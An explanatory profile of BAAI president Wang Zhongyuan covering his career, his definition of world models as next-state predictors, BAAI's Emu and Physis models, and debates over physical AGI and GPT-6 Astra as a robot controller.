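# Wang Zhongyuan of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence: his views on world models, AGI and safety

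## Wang Zhongyuan and the laboratory he leads

Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远) is a Chinese computer scientist and the president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research laboratory known in Chinese as Zhiyuan for short. He became president in early 2024, after about fourteen years in corporate laboratories and internet companies. BAAI released some of China's first large AI models, and people who worked on its projects later founded several of the country's best-known AI companies. As president, Wang has argued in keynotes and press interviews that AI is moving from the digital world into the physical one, and that this move requires more than language models, the technology behind chatbots.

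### From knowledge graphs to BAAI

Wang first worked on language. He joined Microsoft Research Asia in 2010, according to *Zhongyuan Wang*, his profile in MIT Technology Review's 2018 Innovators Under 35 list, and was responsible for the Microsoft Concept Graph, an early large knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a database of things and concepts joined by labelled links, so that a program can look up that a penguin is a bird. Wang's work on interpreting text using a graph with probabilities on its common-sense links won the best-paper award at the ICDE conference in 2015. In 2016 he went to Facebook, where he led a team building software that works out which person, place or thing a phrase refers to. Two years later he moved to Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery and local-services platform, as head of search and language processing. His department there mined billions of customer reviews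 to build a knowledge graph of food and entertainment.

Wang next worked at Kuaishou, a short-video company. Longport's *KUAISHOU AI key figure will leave* names him as a former head of its multimodal work, meaning AI that handles images and video as well as text. The article counts him among executives who have left since 2025. This must be a mistake, because he was already presenting BAAI's annual progress report by June 2024, according to Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024). An unsigned profile page, labindex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, lists him at Kuaishou from 2020 to 2024 and dates his move to BAAI to February 2024. Those dates fit the other evidence, but the page is a less authoritative source.

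The 2018 profile records what Wang believed before large language models. According to the profile, deep learning had made machines good at imitation but left them poor at understanding context. Wang's remedy was to build a knowledge graph of common sense, encyclopedic facts and the relations between things, and to put a reasoning system on top of it. He still complains that AI systems do not understand the world they act in, but he has given up that remedy and now expects a model to absorb the knowledge he once wanted engineers to set out explicitly. In June 2026 he told a Beijing News reporter that even realistic physics simulators have a ceiling, and that a model with enough data would far surpass any engine that people build from their own experience (罗, 2026, *AI的下一场革命，智源“押注”世界模型*).

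Wang gave his fullest account of the move to BAAI in 贝壳财经's *AI浪潮录｜王仲远* (2026), an interview that the business desk of the Beijing News published on 30 November. In 2023, just after GPT-4 came out, he was a vice-president at an internet company and taught a class on AI to third-graders. He showed them how AI could help with a composition and solve maths problems. A girl asked him what we still need to learn, and what we will do in future, if AI can do everything. Wang says the question affected him deeply and that he is still thinking about many of the questions from that time.

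He reasoned, roughly, that large models might well bring about an industrial revolution over decades, and that his own field was causing it. He thought the technology was still young and most needed frontier research, together with some assurance that the results would do good, so he went back to research. ChatGPT had also led him to expect AGI (AI with broad human-level ability) within years rather than decades.

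Wang gave this account from memory almost three years after changing jobs, when BAAI was preparing to publish safety standards for AI in the physical world. Concern about AI's effects on people may have mattered as much to him in 2023 as he now says, but his statements as president begin in 2024, and the evidence for his earlier views is his own recollection.

### What BAAI is for

BAAI opened in November 2018 with AI companies, universities and research institutes among its founding members. It says its purpose is to do long-term research on the fundamentals of AI, as well as to train talent and bring academia and industry together.

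Two other people often speak for the laboratory, and their views sometimes differ from Wang's. Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, is its chairman and presides over the opening of its annual conference. He held Wang's post before him, according to labindex. Zhang Hongjiang is the laboratory's founder and founding chairman. He had been a senior manager at Microsoft and chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Visiting Professor*, a university biography, and he joined the US National Academy of Engineering in 2022 for his work on multimedia computing. By December 2023 he was a venture partner at an investment firm and chaired BAAI's academic advisory committee, according to SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a Singapore government biography.

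Wang and Huang both say that BAAI does what universities cannot do and companies do not want to do. According to Wang, academia has the talent and industry has the resources, and BAAI has to find its place between them. He told 罗 that companies have commercial goals, so they are unlikely to explore as freely as BAAI can, and that somebody has to work on models and methods that may fail. He notes that deep learning goes back to 2006 and the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to 2017, yet language models took off only at the end of 2022. He argues from this that research on the next technology has to start years before there is a product.

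The dates do show a long lag, but they are weaker evidence that companies will not do the early work, since the Transformer came out of Google. Wang's case is stronger for research that takes years and has no obvious owner, which he thinks is true of models for the physical world. He says BAAI's own models of this kind are at least three years from large-scale use.

BAAI hands over a project once it is mature enough for a company to run it better. In March 2021 it released Wudao 1.0, one of the first large models in China. Tang Jie, who had worked on BAAI projects, went on to found Zhipu. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, Liu Zhiyuan founded ModelBest, and Wang He founded the robotics company Galbot. Chinese journalists call BAAI the Whampoa Academy of Chinese AI, after the military school that trained a generation of officers, as in the title of 贝壳财经's *为什么智源是中国AI的黄埔军校？*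 (2026). It is debatable how much credit BAAI can claim for these companies' success. Wang says that BAAI "incubated" Zhipu and ModelBest. In *专访智源研究院院长王仲远*, the business reporter 邱 (2026) writes more modestly that the founders of all four companies did related research there.

Wang does not regard the departures as losses. He told 贝壳财经 that the companies bring BAAI new research money and become its partners, and that the credit need not be BAAI's. Huang, by contrast, called the founding of companies a by-product in an interview that Peking University's *News & Updates* (2025) summarised. He sees BAAI's real task as original "0-to-1" innovation that would make Beijing an international centre of science. The two positions are compatible, but Wang treats the founding of companies as part of the method, which he calls the "BAAI model".

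He contrasts that model with OpenAI's. In its early years, he says, BAAI looked a lot like OpenAI. Both were non-profits, and at BAAI a president ran the laboratory under a council. OpenAI then became a commercial company, while BAAI stayed a non-profit and let companies grow up outside it. The advantage is that researchers can drop a subject when it becomes profitable and start on the next one. Wang says BAAI did this with language models, which it finished exploring about two years before June 2026 and left to companies such as Zhipu and ModelBest. He told 界面新闻 in *专访智源王仲远* (2026) that BAAI no longer does any purely language-model research.

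Wang admits the main drawback of this arrangement, which is that talented people leave. BAAI has tight resources, and he says the most important thing he has learned there is to let go, above all of the idea that such people must stay. BAAI therefore has to keep finding new ones. Chen Boyuan, who leads one of its world-model centres, was a final-year undergraduate in June 2026, and Wang says the two heads of the world-model team emerged from a conversation over boxed lunches. Another drawback bears on Wang's own reasons for joining. If a project leaves BAAI when it becomes commercially useful, the company will make most of the decisions about how people use it. BAAI can still act first, and Wang claims that it looks at the safety conditions for AI in the physical world earlier than companies do.

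Another reason for the change of subject is that a laboratory with limited money has a better chance of leading in a field that nobody yet dominates. Wang told 罗 that BAAI was a follower in the era of language models, began to propose its own technical routes only with multimodal models and, with world models, has its own definition of the problem. This fits poorly with his statement, in the same interview, that BAAI has always been at the forefront of large models.

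### The 2024 forecast

Wang describes BAAI's change of direction as following through on a forecast from its June 2024 conference, his first as president.

A language model works on tokens, which are small units such as a word or a piece of a word. In next-token prediction, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model slightly to make the actual next token more probable. For a text of tokens x₁, …, x_T, training raises the sum of log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) over all positions t. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

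A multimodal model handles images, video or sound as well as text. Engineers often build one by attaching parts to a finished language model that translate pictures into a form it can use. A native multimodal model learns from text, images and video together from the start. If software first turns the pictures into tokens too, the model can use next-token prediction for all of them. BAAI's 2024 example, Emu 3, was a single model that could take in and produce text, images and video. Synced explained that developers at the time mostly had a separate model for each job, such as Stable Diffusion for drawing pictures from text, Sora for making videos and GPT-4V for describing images.

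Embodied intelligence is AI that perceives and acts through a physical body, usually a robot. Many such systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and instructions into movements. BAAI showed one, NaVid, at the same conference. It turned video from a robot's single camera and an instruction in ordinary language directly into movement commands, without a map or depth measurements. BAAI had trained it on synthetic navigation data and reported that it worked in real buildings and outdoors.

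Synced published its account of the forecast two days after the conference closed. Wang credited language models with understanding and reasoning, which he considered pivotal for general AI. But he said that the usual practice of mapping other kinds of data onto a language model was not the final route to an AI that perceives and understands the physical world. That would take a unified, natively multimodal model, which would develop towards a world model (loosely, a model that predicts how the world will change). He also expected large models to merge with smart hardware and move from the digital world into the physical one as embodied intelligence. In science, he expected them to offer new ways to represent knowledge and to speed up the discovery of laws governing the microscopic world. He expected this path to lead eventually to the "Holy Grail of General Artificial Intelligence".

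BAAI had work to show for nearly every stage of the forecast. For language, it had built Tele-FLM-1T, a trillion-parameter model, with China Telecom's AI institute. It had Emu 3 for multimodal models, NaVid and a grasping system for robots, and OpenComplex 2, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, for science. The forecast largely described research BAAI was already doing, so where BAAI later built what it had forecast, that shows consistency more than foresight.

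Wang has since changed his wording. Longport's *A Comprehensive Understanding of the Top 10 AI Technology Trends in 2025* reports that in January 2025 he said native multimodal models, embodied intelligence and AI for science would deepen AI's grasp of the world. A year later he said in a statement carried by the news site TMTPost that the competition was "no longer about how large the parameters are" (Zhang, 2026). By June 2026 he was describing a shorter, more definite path. He told 董 (2026), in *对话智源王仲远*, that it ran very clearly from language models to multimodal models to world models and finally to physical AGI, and the slide behind him showed a roadmap that BAAI had drawn up in 2024. The June 2024 account doesn't mention "physical AGI". It describes the world model as something that multimodal models develop towards, and gives robots and science at least as much space. Synced may have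 paraphrased him loosely, but it seems more likely that Wang has since focused the forecast on the subject that BAAI now cares about most.

The idea did not start with Wang, either. In June 2023 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, spoke to BAAI's conference by video and said that language models were a dead end and world models were the alternative. Zhang Hongjiang said in March 2024 that multimodal models could give robots a brain. His example, recorded in 中国发展研究基金会's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), was a robot that is told to pick the extinct animal out of a pile of toys and picks the dinosaur. Wang's contribution in 2024 was to organize such ideas and commit a laboratory to them. He was also less critical of language models than LeCun, and treated them as a first stage rather than a dead end.

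The forecast's multimodal step has solid support. A *Nature* paper on Emu3 showed that next-token prediction alone could bring one model close to the best specialised systems at both perceiving and generating, according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. There is also a visible shift towards the physical world, which 每日经济新闻's *AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026) traces through BAAI's own conferences. The founders of language-model companies drew the crowds in 2024, robots in 2025 and world models in 2026. Wang thinks this sequence reflects the industry's changing attention. It is weak evidence for the forecast, because BAAI draws up the programme and because robots came before world models, the reverse of the forecast order. Wang in effect corrected the forecast when he told 董 that the deeper BAAI went into practical robotics, the clearer it became that nobody had fully solved the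 underlying model of the physical world. BAAI set up a formal project to build one only at the start of 2026.

At the 2024 conference, Huang gave his own forecast, a five-level timetable for AGI with a framework of risks. He returned to it in a later speech, which 环球网 reported. He also sounds surer than Wang of the route to AGI. Geopolitechs ran an interview with him, largely about Emu3, under a heading stating that the path to AGI "has been found" and that the next step was to explore it fully. Wang told 罗 in June 2026 that research on AI for the physical world was still at a very early stage everywhere, and that neither its concepts nor its technical routes had come close to converging.

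## What Wang means by a world model

Wang reserves the term "world model" for a model that predicts the next physical state of the world. Most of his industry also uses it for video generators and 3D scene builders. He told 贝壳财经 in June 2026 that none of the systems now called world models truly is one.

BAAI had listed world models first in its annual trends report that January. According to *智源研究院发布2026十大AI技术趋势* (勃潺, 2026), BAAI called them the consensus direction for AGI and said next-state prediction might become the new paradigm. It claimed that its own multimodal models had validated this approach. It also predicted a shake-out among robot companies, common protocols that would let software agents work in teams, more synthetic training data (some of it made by world models), and a slump in business uses of AI that would end in the second half of 2026. "Consensus" was an overstatement,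 since Wang himself thought in June that the field was far from converging.

### From the next token to the next state

Wang puts his claim in words and not in symbols, but the two kinds of prediction are easy to compare in standard notation:

- language model: p(x_{t+1} | x₁, …, x_t)
- world model: p(s_{t+1} | s₁, …, s_t, a_t)

Here x is a token and s is a state of the physical world: where things are, how fast they are moving, what they are made of and what holds them together. The extra term, a, is an action that a robot or a person takes. It matters as much as the change from x to s, because it lets a model predict the results of several possible actions and pick the best, rather than only forecast what usually happens next. A technician at BAAI's June conference gave the Global Times, a Beijing newspaper, the example of a robot lining a bin with a plastic bag. A robot running on a VLA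 may have to snatch at the bag several times, the technician said, while one with a world model predicts how several grips would turn out before it moves.

Wang gives the example of a sealed bottle of water and a full cup of coffee side by side on a table (贾, 2026, *智源研究院院长王仲远：AI正从“预测Token”迈向“预测状态”*). People know that if the two fall, the bottle will probably just make a thud and the coffee will spill all over the floor. He calls this knowledge the human world model and says that current AI lacks it.

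In the notation above, the state includes a tightly capped bottle and an open cup full to the brim, and the action is an accidental bump from an elbow. If the cap were loose, the correct prediction for the bottle would change completely, but a photograph of the table would hardly change. A model that predicts the picture well can therefore miss the fact that determines whether the bottle spills. This is a good reason to predict states rather than images.

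The example is a weaker argument against language models, because people have written about spilled coffee so often that any current chatbot can say the coffee will spill. Wang needs a harder version, in which a robot reaches past the cup and has to judge from its camera how far it can nudge the cup before it tips. He came closer to this when he told CGTN (2026) that robots often cannot tell at once, as people can, whether an object is fragile or a situation hazardous.

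### Four requirements

In a June 2026 TMTPost interview, *智源王仲远：世界模型是通往物理AGI之桥*, Wang gives four requirements for a general world model. The first is physical correctness, meaning that dropped objects fall and solid objects do not vanish.

He also wants the model to trace effects to the actions that caused them. If the coffee spills, the model should connect the spill to the elbow and predict no spill if the elbow stays still. A model that has only learned from videos that cups near edges tend to fall would fail at this.

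The third requirement, consistency over long periods, is hard because a model predicting far ahead has to use each prediction as the starting point for the next, so its mistakes carry into later steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets a hundred steps in a row right only about 37% of the time. An Bo, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told the Global Times that errors in today's models compound in this way until pictures blur and objects disappear.

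The last requirement is generality, meaning that the model should work in kitchens and warehouses it has never seen. This requirement separates Wang's goal from existing simulation software. A hand-built physics engine can do well on the other three, but only for the objects and forces that engineers wrote into it. A video generator can be applied to almost any scene, but it is unreliable on the other three. Wang wants one trained model to meet all four requirements, but he states them without thresholds, so two laboratories could disagree about whether a given model had met them.

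### Four existing approaches and a fifth

Wang sorts existing work by what each kind of model is built around. The table shows the classification he gave TMTPost.

| Built around | Example | What the model produces | Wang's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Language models, VLAs | Words, or movements tied to words | It maps everything else onto language |
| Pixels | OpenAI's Sora | The next two-dimensional image | It learns partly from films, so objects vanish or defy gravity |
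| 3D structure | World Labs' Marble | A lasting 3D scene made from one picture | Geometry is not physical state |
| Visual representation | Yann LeCun's JEPA | A compressed code for what comes next in a video | Changes in the code are not physical laws |

Wang is most critical of calling models that predict pixels world models. He considers this the most widespread misuse of the term, and he blames OpenAI for starting it by calling Sora a "world simulator". OpenAI admitted, as The Decoder reported, that the first Sora got breaking glass wrong, that food did not always change when somebody ate it, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, but it argued that larger models would fix this. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* gives the example of object permanence, the fact that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Nobody programmed this into Sora; it emerged as OpenAI used more computing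 power in training. On this view, a model that has to predict every kind of video will learn how things behave, because that is the most efficient way to predict them.

Wang cannot easily dismiss this argument, since his own case against hand-built physics engines also rests on the power of more data. He has to show that the mistakes come from the pixel approach itself and will survive more scale. The Decoder's *AI video generators like OpenAI's Sora don't grasp basic physics, study finds* describes the kind of experiment that could show it. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University gave video models scenes like those in their training data, scenes outside that range, and new combinations of familiar elements. A model that has learned a law should cope with all of these, and one that has memorised patterns should not. The researchers concluded that the models did not grasp the laws.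 That supports Wang about the video models of the time, but it doesn't settle what later ones can learn. (OpenAI had withdrawn the Sora product by 26 April 2026, which is not evidence about its physics either way.)

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who co-founded World Labs, is closer to Wang than his table suggests. Nine days before BAAI's conference opened, her company published *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), which sorts world models by their output. According to a TMTPost summary, a renderer produces images for people to look at; a simulator produces the underlying state, with sound geometry and Newtonian motion; and a planner produces actions. World Labs calls the simulator the most consequential of the three and writes that renderers' beautiful outputs "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot".

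Li also wants world models to represent state, and she shares Wang's complaint about video. Wang's objection that geometry is not physical state applies more to Marble than to Li's programme. He expected such models to serve games, the metaverse and digital twins, but in July World Labs published work on simulated worlds for training and testing robots, and in November it released a new model, Atlas, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*. Their remaining difference is mostly one of method, as Li starts from explicit space and adds physics, while Wang wants a single model to learn both.

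The closest rival to Wang's approach is LeCun's JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which does not generate images. One network compresses the visible part of a video into a list of numbers. A second network predicts the numbers for a hidden part, and training compares its prediction with the numbers computed from the actual hidden part. The model can then ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the flutter of each leaf on a tree, and use its capacity for what matters. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, gave the idea some practical support. After training on internet video and a small amount of robot video, it could plan simple pick-and-place movements for robot arms.

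Wang cites LeCun and agrees with him that generating pixels is different from understanding causes. Both want to predict in a latent space, the compressed representation inside a model. But Wang's objection to JEPA, that the evolution of visual codes is not the evolution of physical laws, applies to every latent space, including BAAI's and any that encode touch or depth. No approach guarantees that a code captures a physical law, since that depends on how well the model predicts.

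Wang told TMTPost that he counts language models as one kind of world model because language already sums up a great deal of knowledge about the world. His coffee example supports this, since "sealed", "fragile" and "hot" describe states that people convey in words and that a camera may miss. BAAI's fifth approach therefore merges the language and visual-representation approaches. One model compresses text, images, video and eventually other senses into a shared latent space, predicts there, and decodes the result into an action, a picture or another output the task needs. Wang says the approach does not fully work yet, so he will not formally name it as a category. He hopes to report in 2027 or 2028 that it works.

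Wang criticises his rivals, but he is relaxed about their differences. He told 贝壳财经 that the competing definitions cause confusion but are part of how a field forms a consensus, and that they bring in people and money. He expects the different routes to meet in the end.

### What BAAI has built and measured

The fifth approach grew out of BAAI's Emu models. Wang is listed as a senior lead on the papers for both Emu3 and Emu3.5.

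*Emu3* (2024) describes a network with eight billion parameters that only predicts the next token. A separate tokenizer turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels, or four video frames of that size, into 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,768. The network then learns from documents that combine text and picture tokens in one sequence. Because picture tokens would otherwise dominate training, BAAI gave errors on them half weight.

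The tests mainly measured picture quality. Three people judged the results for each of 100 prompts, and Emu3 beat SDXL, a well-known open image generator, and roughly matched DALL-E 3. On VBench, a set of video tests, it scored 80.96 overall, against 82.32 for the best of 13 other models. Its videos contained the most movement, but it scored lowest on whether people in them performed the action described in the prompt. For predicting what happens next in a video, the paper gives only examples, in which Emu3 takes two seconds of video and extends it by two more, or by as many as eight.

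The version of this work that *Nature* published in February 2026 included a harder test. BAAI turned Emu3 into a VLA and ran it on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out long chains of tasks. Huang said in the Geopolitechs interview that the model did as well as those designed for robots. This result is better evidence of physical knowledge than attractive video, because a wrong movement makes the task fail. But it supports next-token prediction, the method Wang says AI is moving beyond.

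*Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model four times as large and calls it a world model that "natively predicts the next state across vision and language". BAAI still trained it to predict the next token. Most of its data came from 63 million internet videos, about 790 years of footage, which BAAI converted into still frames interleaved with speech transcripts. The videos included entertainment, gaming and animation, so Wang's complaint that Sora learned from films applies to BAAI's model too.

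The choice of frames matters more. BAAI kept an average of 0.27 frames per second, or about one every four seconds. A cup takes roughly 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so in most of this footage the model would see the cup on the table and then on the floor, but not the fall. A model can learn from such frames that cups break and that cooks chop onions before frying them, but they are a poor way to learn how things move. When Emu3.5 produces continuous video, a separate decoder fills in the motion between its frames. BAAI built that decoder from Wan2.2, an existing video generator, which is the kind of model Wang says is not a world model.

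To measure the new abilities, BAAI had ChatGPT compare Emu3.5's outputs with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

| Task | Emu3.5 preferred | Tie | Gemini preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrated stories | 49.2% | 10.3% | 40.5% |
| Step-by-step visual instructions | 51.5% | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| Exploring a scene | 65.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
| Robot manipulation | 67.1% | 2.4% | 30.5% |

The manipulation result looks most relevant to Wang's claim, but no robot carried out the tasks. Emu3.5 generated pictures of a robot arm completing each task, with a caption for each step. Only ten of the starting scenes were newly taken photographs. BAAI sampled others from its own validation data and made the rest by altering scenes with Gemini. (The paper gives a total of 331 scenes, but its three groups add up to 311.) ChatGPT judged the results on six qualities, only one of which was consistency with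 physical laws. The test compared Emu3.5 with an image generator rather than another world model. BAAI concedes in the paper that it has not yet evaluated some of the new abilities, such as visual instructions, thoroughly enough.

The best sign that Emu3.5 does more than produce pretty pictures is a single example of T-shirt folding. In training, the T-shirts that a robot folded lay with the collar towards the near side of the table. BAAI turned one round and changed the background and camera angle, and Emu3.5 still found the sleeves and collar and showed the folding in the right order. The model evidently recognised the parts of a shirt and how to fold them, but it could do so without representing how cloth slides or how hard to pull.

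Huang makes a larger claim, that Emu3.5 began to understand the dynamics of the physical world as BAAI scaled it up. As evidence on scale, the paper reports that the model's prediction errors on multimodal tasks outside its training data fell with more training. This shows that the model generalises, but a lower average error over tokens can come from predicting textures better as well as from predicting physics better. None of these tests was designed to separate laws from patterns, as the ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers' tests were.

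Emu3.5's speed also shows why BAAI wanted to stop predicting pictures. Generating one large image token by token took 512 seconds. BAAI cut this to 22 seconds by predicting an image's tokens in parallel, and to 10 seconds with faster software, with almost no loss of quality. Ten seconds is impressive for an image generator but far too slow for a robot that has to catch a falling cup.

BAAI launched two models in June 2026, Physis-v0.1 and RoboBrain Orca. According to TMTPost, Physis-v0.1 encodes video, depth, 3D point clouds, and force and touch feedback as "physical state tokens" in one latent space, and predicts the next state there instead of predicting pixels and frames. RoboBrain Orca applies the same principle to robots. From one internal state, it can produce reasoning in words, a picture of what will happen, or a decision about how to move. BAAI intends it for long stretches of unsupervised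 work in warehouses and hotels.

These designs match Wang's definition much better than the Emu models do. Touch and force data, for instance, provide information about a cup that a photograph can't. But TMTPost's description of the designs contains no measurements, and neither does CGTN's report of the launch, which repeats BAAI's description of Physis as the world's first general world foundation model. At the conference, robots using world models lined bins and wrapped flowers, but technicians said that changing a duvet cover was still too hard for them. Such demonstrations cannot show how much next-state prediction contributed without success rates or a comparison with the same robots running without the world model.

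### A definition and a bet

Wang's definition is a choice about how to use the term, and the idea behind it is old. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, have long described an environment by the probability of the next state given the present state and an action. Li's essay starts from the same tradition. The definition is still useful because it specifies what a model has to get right, so output that merely looks convincing is not enough.

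The contrast between tokens and states is less sharp than the slogan suggests. If Physis turns states into tokens, then predicting the next state is a form of next-token prediction with different contents. This is close to the position of Huang, who told Geopolitechs that next-token prediction can model any kind of data, including robot actions, and that the problem is a shortage of language data, not the method. Wang calls the change a major paradigm shift, but by BAAI's own account of its models, the bigger change is in what the tokens represent.

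The definition rests on a hypothesis that one large model can learn physical states from data across many settings, and that robots will work better for it. Researchers could test this fairly by loosening the cap on the bottle and leaving everything else alone, or by training a model on slow collisions and testing it on fast ones. BAAI's published results on the Emu models do not include tests of this kind.

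Wang told the Global Times that the real effect of world models on robots remains to be seen. He told 贝壳财经 that the field resembles language models in 2012, when deep learning was taking off but networks could still solve only fairly specific problems. It took ten years to get from there to ChatGPT, and he thinks three to five years may be enough this time to gather the data, which he considers the main obstacle.

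He also thinks that researchers extract too little from the data they have. His example is a two-year-old girl who learned to unwrap sweets from short videos, without her parents teaching her. But she had already had two years' practice in using her hands. The comparison with 2012 has a similar weakness. The text that made ChatGPT possible was accumulating on the internet anyway, because people write for their own reasons. Nobody records the force of their grip on a coffee cup unless asked to, so researchers will have to collect most of the data that Physis needs deliberately.

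## AGI in the digital world and in the physical world

Wang believes that AI has already reached AGI level in some kinds of work, mostly on computers, and that robots are a long way behind. He told 贝壳财经 in autumn 2026 that he used to think the super-intelligent assistants of science-fiction films were forty or fifty years away. He cut his estimate to four or five years because of GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, which means 2027 or 2028 if counted from 2023. He now thinks some degree of AGI may arrive in the next year or two, or may exist already, because recent models show AGI-level ability in programming, mathematics and science.

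"Some degree of AGI" is too vague to be proved wrong, but the digital progress Wang points to is real. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its executives welcomed people to the AGI era. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6 Astra全面解析* (2026), the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzles without rules or instructions. People average 48%, and the best score half a year earlier was 0.51%.

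Wang gives several reasons why physical AGI is much further off. A model for the physical world has to work with a particular body and account for how each action changes its surroundings. Every new task takes time and money to learn. People can sometimes repair the harm that software does, but a robot's mistake, such as handing an old person scalding water, may do permanent harm.

He adds that large models have probably passed the Turing test in some sense, while no robot can pass the "coffee test". He does not explain the term, which usually refers to a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. A robot must enter a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee, which includes finding the machine, the coffee and a mug, and working out which buttons to press. Any chatbot can describe these steps. The test is a better measure than "some degree of AGI" because the result is easy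 to check, but a robot that passed might still be unable to do other household tasks, such as folding a shirt.

### Huang and Zhu on AGI

Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, does not divide AGI in two as Wang does. In an interview with the media outlet The Intellectual, which Geopolitechs carried in early 2026, he said that AGI "has already been realized to a certain extent". He defines AGI as a system that can do a wide variety of tasks, as people can. If the definition required self-awareness, he would say that AGI has not been achieved, or at least that the question is open. He thinks AGI can be achieved before anyone understands how the models work, just as the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was a mature science.

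Huang is closer to Wang on the physical world than this suggests. He says that a robot able to cross a room without hitting the table still lacks much of the information it needs, such as whether a wall is concrete, wood or glass. He proposes adding more kinds of data, including molecular measurements, to next-token prediction. That might teach a robot what a wall is made of, but it would not address Wang's other concerns, such as the cost of deployment and the consequences of a mistake.

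Zhu Songchun, who heads the separate Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks the companies are going in the wrong direction. In remarks published in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he said most company people who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use the term to raise money. Zhu sees AGI as an agent that develops in stages. His agent Tongtong started with a table of toys, moved on to a room and then a flat with a family, and now solves problems in a simulated town, such as finding out who is responsible for a stray cat. Wang also wants AI to learn from the consequences of its actions, but he says he has always believed in the language-model route. Tongtong's progress doesn't settle the question of physical AGI either, because its town is digital.

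### Can GPT-6 Astra replace robot models?

OpenAI's launch report for Astra did not mention robots. 钛媒体's *Agent、机器人与制药，谁先被GPT-6 Astra改写？* recounts that within weeks, people in the field were half-joking that robotics had waited years for its "GPT moment" and it had turned out to be GPT itself. An OpenAI employee had connected the model to a cheap robot arm, which painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and improved with each attempt.

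Earlier language models could instruct a robot to pick up a rag, but a VLA or other software had to work out the movement. Astra can choose the movement itself. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Astra three camera views and the position of the robot's arms. Astra returned a point in space for a gripper to move to, and ordinary geometry software turned this into joint angles. After the robot moved, Astra received new pictures and the gripper's distance from its target, then chose the next point. The researchers did not train Astra on robot data.

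They ran Astra on all 42 tasks in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, fifty times each. It succeeded in 22.48% of trials, more than any of the 40 public robot models on the leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, managed 19.34%. The two models were good at very different things:

| Type of task | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Long sequences | 8.25% | 19.50% |
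| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open-ended | 31.00% | 2.08% |

Astra may have had a slight advantage, because the researchers gave it written task descriptions that the robot models did not get. It also held first place only briefly, according to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). The comparison with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 is more striking, because that model succeeded in 0.88% of trials with the same set-up.

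Astra was far ahead on easier tasks. Galbot, one of the companies BAAI incubated, tested it on RoboLab, where a single arm mostly picks things up and puts them down. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reported 49 successes in 50 attempts, against 18 for π0.5, a well-known VLA.

Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, wrote that putting Astra into his laboratory's robot framework had raised its scores on every benchmark to about 99% overnight, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough, and that GPT-7 might solve embodied intelligence outright next year.

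They have a good argument. In one generation, general models went from almost no success to first place, though no one was developing them for robots, so the next generation could go much further. General models may also be able to handle touch, which seemed to need specialised models. A Tsinghua team gave Astra a few demonstrations and showed it touch-sensor readings as images. Its average success rate rose from 76.3% to 93.8%, and its success rate at pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%.

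At BAAI's open day on 24 November 2026, a reporter asked Wang about the view that Astra was physical AI's "GPT-3.5 moment". Wang said he did not yet see it that way, according to 界面新闻. He said GPT-3.5 had solved many of the hard problems of language processing. General models had made progress in understanding and planning for the physical world, he said, but had not solved the problems of time, cost, efficiency or deployment on real machines.

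The measurements support him on time and cost. 数智前线 reports that Astra averaged 18.56 seconds per decision in an Nvidia test, and that putting a pen in a pen holder took more than four hours and cost $55 in another. In one of Galbot's walking tests, 30 seconds of movement required 250 decisions of almost 40 seconds each, so the simulation was paused for nearly three hours in total. BMW's production line, by comparison, allows 37 seconds to load a part. Controlling the robot directly in 50 RoboDojo attempts used 1.132 billion tokens.

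Wang also objects to relying on the cloud. If the robots on a production line depend on a distant data centre, he says, one network fluctuation could cause a mistake that costs the factory tens of millions of yuan. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, similarly told Williams that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would probably still need a small local model in case its connection failed.

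Finally, Wang said he had not seen Astra deployed on any production line. It is unclear whether any factory has used it since. Robots have reached production lines, however. The robot maker AgiBot says its machines carried out nearly 65,000 operations over six days at an electronics factory, with 99.99% success, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！智元姚卯青*. This is the company's own figure for a repetitive job, but it is the kind of evidence Wang wants to see for Astra.

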